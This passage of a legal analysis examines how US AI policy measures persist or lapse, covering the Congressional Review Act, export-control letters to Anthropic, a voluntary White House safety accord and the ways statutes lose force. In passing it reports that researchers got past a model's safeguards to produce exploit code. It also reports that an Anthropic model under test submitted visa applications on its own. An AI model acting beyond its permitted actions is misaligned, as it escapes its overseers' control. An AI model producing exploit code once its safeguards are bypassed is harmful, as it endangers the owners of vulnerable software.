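New officials who disliked the rule would probably have stopped enforcing it in January anyway. The disapproval would matter more in 2033 or 2037, when a president who wanted the reports again could not simply reissue the rule. Commerce would have to write a different one, and how different it must be is unclear. For example, the old rule might have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Commerce raised the threshold to 10^27 because training runs had grown, the new rule might cover much the same companies. Batkins and White raise a similar problem with a salary threshold for overtime pay that rises only with inflation.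 They conclude that rules built on numbers are the hardest to bring back.

Commerce could still survey companies directly, as it did in 2024. A request to a few named companies looks more like a rule for particular parties, which the Congressional Review Act does not cover. A survey would therefore be less exposed to congressional disapproval than a regulation, although a new president could end it more easily.

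The department could avoid the second review by finishing a rule before the cut-off, which was estimated at 21 August in 2020 and about 1 August in 2024. Hart-Curran cites an account of how the Biden administration completed important rules early for this reason. The reporting rule under Order 14110 was not among them. Commerce did not publish the proposed rule until after the 2024 cut-off, so the next Congress could have reviewed the final rule however quickly officials had worked.

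Divided government would also change the result, because a Senate controlled by the outgoing president's party could refuse to pass the resolution. The new president would then have to rely on non-enforcement and formal repeal, and a later president could undo both.

### If Congress had disapproved the AI Diffusion Rule

If Congress had passed a resolution against the AI Diffusion Rule and Trump had signed it in May 2025, the earlier text of the export regulations would have returned automatically, including the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. This would have spared exporters much of the confusion of the following year.

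It is harder to say whether Commerce could then have issued its licensing rule of November 2026. If judges compared whole rules, as the *Ohio Telecom* majority did, Commerce very probably could have, because the November rule was much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule and set no national limits.

On Griffin's reading, judges would have to look at each part of the November rule:

| Part of the November 2026 rule | Same part in the AI Diffusion Rule? | Likely result on Griffin's reading |
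|---|---|---|
| Licences for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | No | Allowed |
| Licences for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Partly | Uncertain |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | Yes | Not allowed |
| Wider control over foreign-made chips | Yes | Not allowed |

The five-country requirement is the hardest to judge. Under both rules, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, so exporters would have a serious argument that the rules are substantially the same. Commerce could answer that it had dropped the national limits and exempted companies based in the United States, which changed who bore most of the burden. Griffin might accept that as more than a technical change.

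A disapproval would have put the last two parts at the most risk. Commerce actually kept them, but after a disapproval it would have had to reissue them in nearly the same words. Congress might have barred both unintentionally, because the fixed wording of a resolution does not let Congress keep parts of a rule.

The bar might also have been hard to enforce in court. The telephone companies could use the ordinary procedure for challenging FCC orders, but a chip exporter would have to argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers. An express ban by Congress would be good evidence of that, though a court might still conclude that only Congress should enforce the bar.

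No resolution against the AI Diffusion Rule became law, and no member of Congress seems to have introduced one. The new administration had little need for one, because its officials could set the rule aside themselves and wanted to be free to write a replacement.

GAO decided that the May 2025 press release, which promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, was itself a rule, so Congress could disapprove the press release as well. The decision appeared in the Congressional Record on 18 May 2026 (congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026), which by Senate practice started the time limits for a disapproval resolution. Senators who wanted the AI Diffusion Rule enforced could have sought a vote on such a resolution, but Trump would probably have vetoed it. None had become law by August, and Commerce repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November.

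The November 2026 rule reached Congress too late in the session for a full review, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 will have a second chance to disapprove it. Trump is unlikely to sign a resolution against his own administration's rule. The new review period will end long before the next president takes office in January 2029, so a successor who opposes the rule will have to rely on non-enforcement, repeal or an ordinary act of Congress.

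## Company-specific directives and voluntary commitments

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to share new models with the government before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models. In September, six companies signed a one-page safety accord. None of these actions produced a regulation that an agency would have to repeal, and any of them could end overnight. Yet the letter cut off existing users of the models, which neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Diffusion Rule did.

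### The invitation in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending government computers and critical infrastructure against hackers, but Section 3 deals with new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners.

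Trump did not define a trusted partner or say how long the partners could have a model before the public got it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could stay with these partners indefinitely. It also offers a legal reason for making the process voluntary: Trump cited no particular statute, and without one he could not have required developers to ask permission.

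Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and elsewhere in the order Trump preserved agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore still require a licence under the export statute.

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework for sharing models. They finished on time, but the White House decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the text, the participants' names and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)).

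On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. It did have to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

- a seven-page framework dated 31 July;
- a draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a model.

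The messages, which run from 25 June to 17 September, show that officials were approving partners five weeks before they had a finished framework, so the practice did not depend on it.

Officials can rewrite the seven-page framework without changing the order, and nobody outside the process would know. Developers cannot hold them to the current version, because Trump specified that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Companies can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the government may miss dangerous models if major developers stay out or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

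### Ninety minutes' notice

Anthropic's Fable 5 was a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. The company showed the government the model before releasing it. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and used Fable to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives later signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, some observers suspected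 that the government was singling it out.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Wilful violations of the export statute can carry up to 20 years in prison. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

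The department could not have achieved this by enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, because ordinary customers never received Fable's weights and could have kept using the model.

Commerce relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He said nothing about Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments from Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in the withdrawal letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

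Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested the safeguards and approved of them. So the testing staff who had remained after the revocation of Order 14110 helped end a restriction imposed under a different power.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can therefore issue or reverse such a directive without waiting for other departments to agree. By contrast, disagreement among officials probably delayed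 the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Is using a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two provisions. 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

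Both provisions cover exports, but it is doubtful that using Fable counts as receiving one. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if it involves a "release" of the technology or its source code. Fable users see its answers but not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release.

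Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But the regulations already exclude a program's object code, the form that computers run, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that distillation should be treated the same way. This is a persuasive reading of the regulations, though distillation may well be a more serious threat in practice than reverse engineering.

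The bureau's old advice that remote use is not an export also counts against Commerce. That advice was still on the bureau's website in June. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the export statute to remote access, which suggests its members thought the bureau lacked power over such access. But courts usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law.

Lutnick's choice of provisions created further problems. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in named countries, but Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign user, even in allied countries. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement under that section.

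Section 4817 has no such geographical limit, and Congress mentioned telling a company that it needs a licence as one way to impose an interim control. But the section applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. If officials had not already identified these models this way, Kessler's answer to the committee would be awkward for the government in court.

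Writing before the letter became public, Rozenshtein nevertheless found the government's authority "facially plausible". Model weights fit the definition of technology well, so Commerce could at least control who handles them. Some of a model's answers might also qualify, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and hacking tools can be controlled items. If Anthropic could not reliably block such answers, officials could defend a complete ban on foreign access as a precaution. That argument depends on how well the safeguards worked, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick also restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers, so the government's lawyers would have had to defend the letter on grounds it did not give.

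The restriction ended before any court had ruled on its legality. Legion, a legal technology company whose employees in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute. That kind of argument had the best chance of succeeding, because the statute exempts the department from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government a reason to ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot.

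Anthropic had the most at stake but did not sue. HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic may have got a faster and better result by cooperating. A company losing customers every day has little reason to spend months establishing a precedent that would also help its competitors.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed an accord that did not rest on any legal power. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), they agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text mentions future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

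The companies and Trump's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

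These deadlines make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor. They are much less useful for judging whether its models are safe, because a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and weak standards.

In October, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders had already tried something closer to a command. They told all AI companies to report such incidents and correct them at once, and warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Something firmer could replace the accord soon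 after its deadlines pass, or the task force could finish its work and leave nobody to check compliance.

### What would end a promise

An earlier set of promises suggests how commitments like these lose force. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect (Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023)). No such federal regulation took effect, and Trump had no legal instrument to revoke, so the commitments never formally ended. But after the officials who had negotiated them left office in January 2025, companies had only their own reasons to keep them. Three years after the first promises, a different White House was asking for new ones.

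| Arrangement | What would end it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under Order 14409 | Revocation of the order, an unannounced rewrite, or companies declining to take part | Nobody directly |
| Letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 | A new letter (as on 30 June) or a court ruling | Commerce and federal prosecutors |
| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June 2026 | A new agreement, or neglect by either side | Commerce, by trying to reimpose the controls |
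| White House Accord | A company's withdrawal, lost official interest, or a law in its place | Nobody directly; regulators and investors if a company misleads them |
| Commitments of July 2023 | By their terms, regulations on the same issues | The same as for the accord |

Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department are the strongest promises in the table, because Lutnick wrote that the department might reimpose the licence requirement if the company failed to keep them. Spencer Fane points out that Anthropic has no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the detailed terms are undisclosed. It is therefore hard to know what would lead the department to reimpose the requirement.

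Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking the accord. But soon after the 2023 commitments, lawyers argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce such promises under its power over deceptive practices. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, who criticized the commitments in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, cited a press report that a commission official saw departures from them as possible deception. They also objected that companies might not have been free to refuse the commitments.

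The commission can enforce some promises more easily than others. If a company announced that it had hired an outside auditor when it had not, the statement would be plainly false. "Minimum internal standards" are much harder to enforce, because each company writes its own. It would also be difficult to accuse a company of deception if it openly abandoned the accord, at least for its conduct afterward.

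A successful case could bind a company for a long time, since the commission's orders usually last 20 years, but commissioners can reopen them. In December 2025, citing Trump's AI policy, they set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, about a year after finalising it. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines, so for now the same administration would decide whether to punish a company that breaks its promise.

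Enforcers outside the federal executive may matter more over time. State attorneys general can enforce their own states' laws against deceptive practices, and investors can sue a listed company, such as Google, Meta or Nvidia, over false statements that affected its share price. A change of president would not remove either risk, although both depend on what the company has told people.

### Has the government created a licensing system?

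Some analysts see these separate acts as a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached that conclusion on 26 June, and Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) did so three days later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case, conceding that no single step created a licensing system but arguing that the steps together did.

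On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. OpenAI behaved much as it would have under a licensing law, waiting for officials to agree before selling its product widely.

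Kessler came close to confirming the threat behind the requests. When a House committee member asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

But the process lacks several features of an ordinary licensing system. No federal rule requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model. People outside the process do not know what a developer must show to win approval, and the Foundation for American Innovation argues that even the administration did not know.

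The most important difference is that a licensed company can usually rely on its permission until the government shows a reason to revoke it. Anthropic had previewed Fable to the government but still had to switch it off within days of release. The approval OpenAI received gave it no legal protection against a similar letter.

"Informal veto" therefore describes what happened in June and July more accurately than "licensing system". It is less predictable for companies than licensing, and in one respect it reaches further than the law behind it. Commerce can use export controls to restrict foreign users' access to a model, but not Americans' access. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. But OpenAI agreed to the government's request to keep GPT-5.6 from most American customers as well, which the government probably could not have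 ordered.

The evidence is weaker for the months that followed. The 28 messages in the government's list show that officials were still clearing partners in mid-September, but those messages were about early access, which Trump's order openly provides for. They do not show that developers needed approval to release a model to the public.

How long the veto lasts will depend on whether companies keep treating official requests as orders. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Just Security suggests that large developers might keep cooperating anyway, because they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, which could strengthen their position against smaller rivals. If so, early access could outlast the order that introduced it, even without any threat from Commerce.

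Better technology for identifying foreign users could also weaken the veto. During the June shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship. A developer that can reliably identify foreign users could obey a future letter and keep serving Americans, though obeying would still be costly.

### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Lutnick's withdrawal ended Anthropic's duty to obtain a licence, but not the power that Commerce claims under the Export Control Reform Act. Revoking Order 14409 would not end that power either, because Lutnick did not rely on the order. The power would also remain after Trump leaves office.

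Commerce has used is-informed letters repeatedly, and their effects have lasted for very different lengths of time. Its August 2022 letter to Nvidia led to general controls that are still in force. In April 2025 the department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell another chip, the H20, to China. By July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters often come before broader public restrictions. No general rule on access to models followed the Anthropic letter. Mayer Brown suggests that officials who wanted one could place models of a certain ability in the regulations' temporary category for items not yet on the control list.

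Withdrawing a letter quickly can help preserve the power behind it. If the restriction had lasted a year, a judge might have ruled that using a model is not an export, and later administrations would then have had to ask Congress for new authority. Because it ended in less than three weeks, Commerce kept a power that many lawyers doubt but no court has rejected. This could happen again because a company with 90 minutes to comply will usually obey first and negotiate afterwards.

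Legion could try to keep its case going by arguing that Commerce had expressly reserved the right to act again. Courts sometimes hear a challenge to a withdrawn measure if the government is likely to repeat it. But Commerce's warning was addressed to Anthropic and depended on that company's conduct, so a customer might struggle to show that it faced the same threat. If no court settles the question, the next president could send a similar letter to any developer on the first day in office.

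## How long federal statutes last and how they lose force

Statutes are harder to remove than any of the executive measures. The commerce secretary ended the restriction on Anthropic's models with one letter, but ending a statutory duty normally requires both houses of Congress and the president. Officials and legislators can still make a statute ineffective without repealing it.

### Why Congress seldom repeals a law

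Repealing a statute requires another bill, which needs a majority in the House and, because of the filibuster, usually 60 of the 100 senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Neither party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010, so a repeal usually needs votes from the party that wanted the law, and those votes are scarce. Over a 30-year period, majority parties clearly achieved only 10 of 254 policy priorities (4%) without minority support, according to Maryland Today's *Majority party rules?*.

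Repeals go through the same votes as new laws, but Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives three reasons why they are harder to pass. Supporters of a new law can win votes by changing its content or adding favours, whereas a repeal offers a fixed choice between the law and whatever came before it. Groups that benefit from a law organise to defend it. The party that passed the law also resists giving its rivals a victory, even if the law works badly. Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either house, after allowing for other features of the bills.

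A frontier AI law might have few organised defenders. Levmore argues in *Interest groups and the durability of law* that groups seeking durable laws prefer spending programmes to regulation, especially those that create physical assets later lawmakers have no reason to dismantle. Nobody earns money from a duty to report test results, except perhaps the auditors and testing firms that developers hire.

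### The exception for budget bills

Congress delayed the methane charge through reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation rules exclude provisions that do not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to their policy.

Republicans used this procedure against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. They had held more than fifty symbolic votes against it in six years, according to the publisher's account of Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse*, but when they controlled both houses and the presidency in 2017, they failed to repeal most of it. The Senate rejected even a narrow version by 51 votes to 49. That December, Republicans used a budget bill to cut the penalty for not having insurance to $0. The requirement to buy insurance is still in the U.S. Code, but people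 who ignore it face no penalty.

Doing the same to a frontier AI law would be harder. The insurance penalty affected the budget by hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade, whereas fines on a few developers would raise so little that the Senate's parliamentarian might well call their budgetary effect incidental.

Spending programmes lack that protection. In July 2025 Congress cut back many of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits through a budget law that passed the Senate 51 to 50. Ragusa had expected the act's clean-energy subsidies to be hard to repeal, partly because many went to Republican districts, and eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to rush into repealing the credits. Levmore is probably right that spending creates stronger defenders, but its opponents need fewer votes to cut it.

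### How long laws last

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, used newspapers and reference books to list major repeals from 1877 to 2012, then applied survival analysis, the method Thrower used for executive orders. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long absence. For the Republicans of 1995, who met both conditions, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in party unity raised the probability of a repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. Tax laws and wartime laws were also more likely to be repealed.

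Ragusa finds that a law's risk of repeal falls sharply about ten years after it passes, and attributes this to entrenchment. Another possible reason is that Congress repeals the most disliked laws early, leaving those that were always less likely to be repealed. Either way, a frontier AI law would be at greatest risk in its first decade, when developers would still be deciding how much to invest in complying with it.

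Amendment is much more common than repeal. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant laws lasted before Congress amended them. Congress tended to amend a law sooner if it had passed under divided government or while the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. In a later project summary in the grants database Grantome, they report that less divisive and less complex laws also lasted longer. They add that firms have little reason to invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to change. An amended law has not necessarily lost force, because an amendment can also strengthen a law.

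Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed every federal domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They found that terminations and restructurings were common, contrary to the popular belief that government programmes never end. A programme was less likely to last when the partisan makeup of Congress differed more from that of the Congress that created it.

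The largest dataset is in Whyman's *The roots of legislative durability* (2016), a dissertation that traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 through the volumes of the U.S. Code. The most durable provisions had gone through long deliberation, usually in several committees, and had come to a vote before the last moments of a session. Durable laws also tended not to contain unrelated provisions.

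Whyman concludes that compromise produces lasting law, whereas Maltzman and Shipan found that united coalitions write more durable laws than diverse ones. These results are partly compatible because they measure different things, and Congress can amend a long statute several times while most of its provisions survive. Maltzman and Shipan's finding on divisiveness also supports Whyman, since a law that passes easily in both parties has fewer opponents later. For frontier AI, Whyman's results give reason for caution about the usual shortcut of attaching a short bill to an annual defence act or a year-end spending package.

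These studies do not show how many times longer a statute lasts than an executive order. Thrower counted revocations of all kinds of orders, including routine ones, while Ragusa and Birkhead counted only prominent repeals and Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments. Presidents also often issue an order because Congress will not pass a law, so an order's short life may reflect weak support as much as its legal form. The direction of the results is easier to compare, since both orders and statutes are more vulnerable once power passes to people who disagree with those who made them.

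None of these studies counts non-enforcement. In all of them, a law that the government ignored for a year would still be alive.

### Six ways to weaken a law without repealing it

| Route | What happens | How the duty could return |
|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement | Officials decline to apply the law | New officials apply it, perhaps to past violations |
| Withheld money or staff | Congress bars spending on enforcement, or an agency lacks the people to do it | Congress restores the money, or the agency hires |
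| Missing regulations | An agency never writes the rules that the law depends on | The agency writes them, perhaps under a court order |
| Delay by amendment | Congress moves the date on which a duty begins | The new date arrives |
| Expiry | A sunset clause takes effect | Congress renews the law |
| Court invalidation | Judges hold that all or part of the law is unconstitutional | Congress passes a different law, or a later court overrules the decision |

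### Non-enforcement: the TikTok law

TikTok is a rare case in which the government tried to impose much the same policy by executive order and then by statute. In August 2020 President Trump used the emergency powers act to ban transactions with the app because he considered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, a security threat. Federal judges blocked the ban before it took effect, partly because the act exempts informational materials. Biden revoked the order in June 2021.

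In April 2024 Congress passed a law against TikTok, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, as part of a foreign aid package. It gave ByteDance, TikTok's owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell by then, app stores and hosting companies had to stop serving the app or face civil fines of up to $5,000 per user, according to Savage. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum fine was roughly $850 billion.

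In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), decided on 17 January, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a free speech challenge to the law. The outgoing Biden administration indicated the same day that it would not enforce the ban, as Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) reported. On 20 January, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days and to assure companies in writing that they had not broken the law.

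Congress had allowed a single 90-day extension if the president certified that a sale was under way. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn’t* points out that Trump could not truthfully certify this and instead repeatedly promised not to enforce the law. Despite these public promises, Apple and Google obeyed the law for more than three weeks. They did not return TikTok to their app stores until February, after a letter from Attorney General Pam Bondi.

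In later letters, Bondi claimed to be "irrevocably relinquishing" the government's claims against some companies. She also argued that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs, which the law did not limit. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let a president override Congress on a foreign affairs question, but it confined that decision to the recognition of foreign states and their territory. Bondi's reading also leaves little purpose for the narrow extension that Congress wrote.

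Rozenshtein thinks the letters probably would not bind a future administration, and Lawfare called the companies' reliance on such promises "remarkably risky". An administration taking office in January 2029 would still have time to sue over conduct during most of 2025, as with past chip shipments, but it would have to persuade a judge to punish companies for relying on the attorney general's written assurances.

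In September 2025, more than eight months after the ban took effect, Trump certified a deal to transfer TikTok's American business to a new company. Lawfare doubted that the deal met the law's terms. According to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), ByteDance kept 19.9% of the new company, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary.

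So the president suspended the TikTok law almost as easily as the Commerce Department suspended the AI Diffusion Rule. Unlike Commerce, however, he could not repeal what he had suspended. He had to keep renewing his promise not to enforce the law, persuade Congress to change it, or arrange a sale that he could present as complying with it. Even unenforced, the law very probably helped bring about the sale, which the 2020 order had not achieved, although nobody can know what ByteDance would have agreed to without it.

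### Expiry: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with each other or the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years.

| Dates | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
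| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended by the law that ended the shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Renewed, with retroactive effect from the first lapse |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by a stopgap spending law |

The lapses in CISA 2015 did not remove protection for information that companies had already shared (Mayer Brown, 2025), and they did not forbid further sharing. But companies that kept sharing in October 2025 took a legal risk that Congress removed only in February 2026, by backdating the renewal, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.

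The law expired despite support from both parties. A House committee voted unanimously to extend it to 2035, and the Senate's ten-year bills have sponsors in both parties. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the main obstacle is Rand Paul, the chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and has refused to let a long extension advance without it. The sunset clause meant that he could let the protections lapse by preventing a vote, instead of needing majorities in both houses to repeal them. The short renewals have passed inside spending bills that Congress could not easily reject, as have recent extensions of the Defense Production Act.

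The effect on companies seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much, but that uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries were still asking Congress to extend the law to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

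Supporters of sunset clauses hope that they make Congress review old laws. Such reviews would be useful for AI. Daniel, for example, wants to update the definitions in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover distillation attacks. But the February renewal changed only the law's expiration date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses generally fail to deliver the benefits their supporters claim and that they harm the legislative process.

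An activity can sometimes continue after the law that authorised it expires. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies, expired earlier in 2026. The programme can continue until March 2027, when its last annual court certification ends (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

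### Money, missing rules, delays and court rulings

Marijuana is illegal under federal law, but since December 2014 annual spending laws have barred the Justice Department from using its funds to interfere with states' medical marijuana programmes. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with state law could use this restriction to block their prosecution. The judges also warned that Congress could restore the funding at any time, and that prosecutors could then pursue offences committed while they lacked it.

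Staff shortages weaken a law in a less visible way. Daniel says the federal cybersecurity agency has been sending fewer alerts, and attributes this to lower "staffing and dollars". The information-sharing law was in force for most of that period.

Missing regulations can delay a law for years. In July 2010 Congress told lenders to collect data on credit applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or minorities. Officials setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2011 that they could wait to comply until the bureau had written the rules. It finished them in March 2023, almost thirteen years after Congress passed the law. An AI statute that required an agency to define "frontier model" before any duties began could be delayed in the same way.

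Congress may delay a provision by amendment and later repeal it. The Affordable Care Act included a 40% tax on the most expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it to 2020, then to 2022, and repealed it in December 2019, before anyone had paid it. Scheffler (2024) calls such lost provisions the "ghosts" of the Affordable Care Act and traces them partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a bill pass make the resulting law easier to undo. For example, a distant start date reduces opposition to the bill, but it also means nobody depends on the provision yet when opponents try to repeal it. Congress may also repeal the methane charge, which it has postponed to 2034.

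The Supreme Court also weakened the same law in 2012. The law had required states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their federal Medicaid money. The Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing funds in this way, so the extension became optional. Ten states had still not adopted it in 2025.

### Who can make the government enforce a statute?

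Congress can try to limit officials' discretion by writing that they "shall" act instead of "may". Under the TikTok law, the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations and pursue those the investigations confirm, but no enforcement followed. Mandatory wording helps only if someone can sue and judges are willing to apply it.

In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states tried to make the executive enforce an immigration law under which officials "shall" arrest certain noncitizens. The states said the Biden administration was making too few arrests, which cost them money. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. Courts have traditionally left decisions about whom to arrest or prosecute to the executive, and the majority followed that tradition. Like *Heckler v. Chaney*, the decision left some room for a challenge if officials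 abandoned their duties completely.

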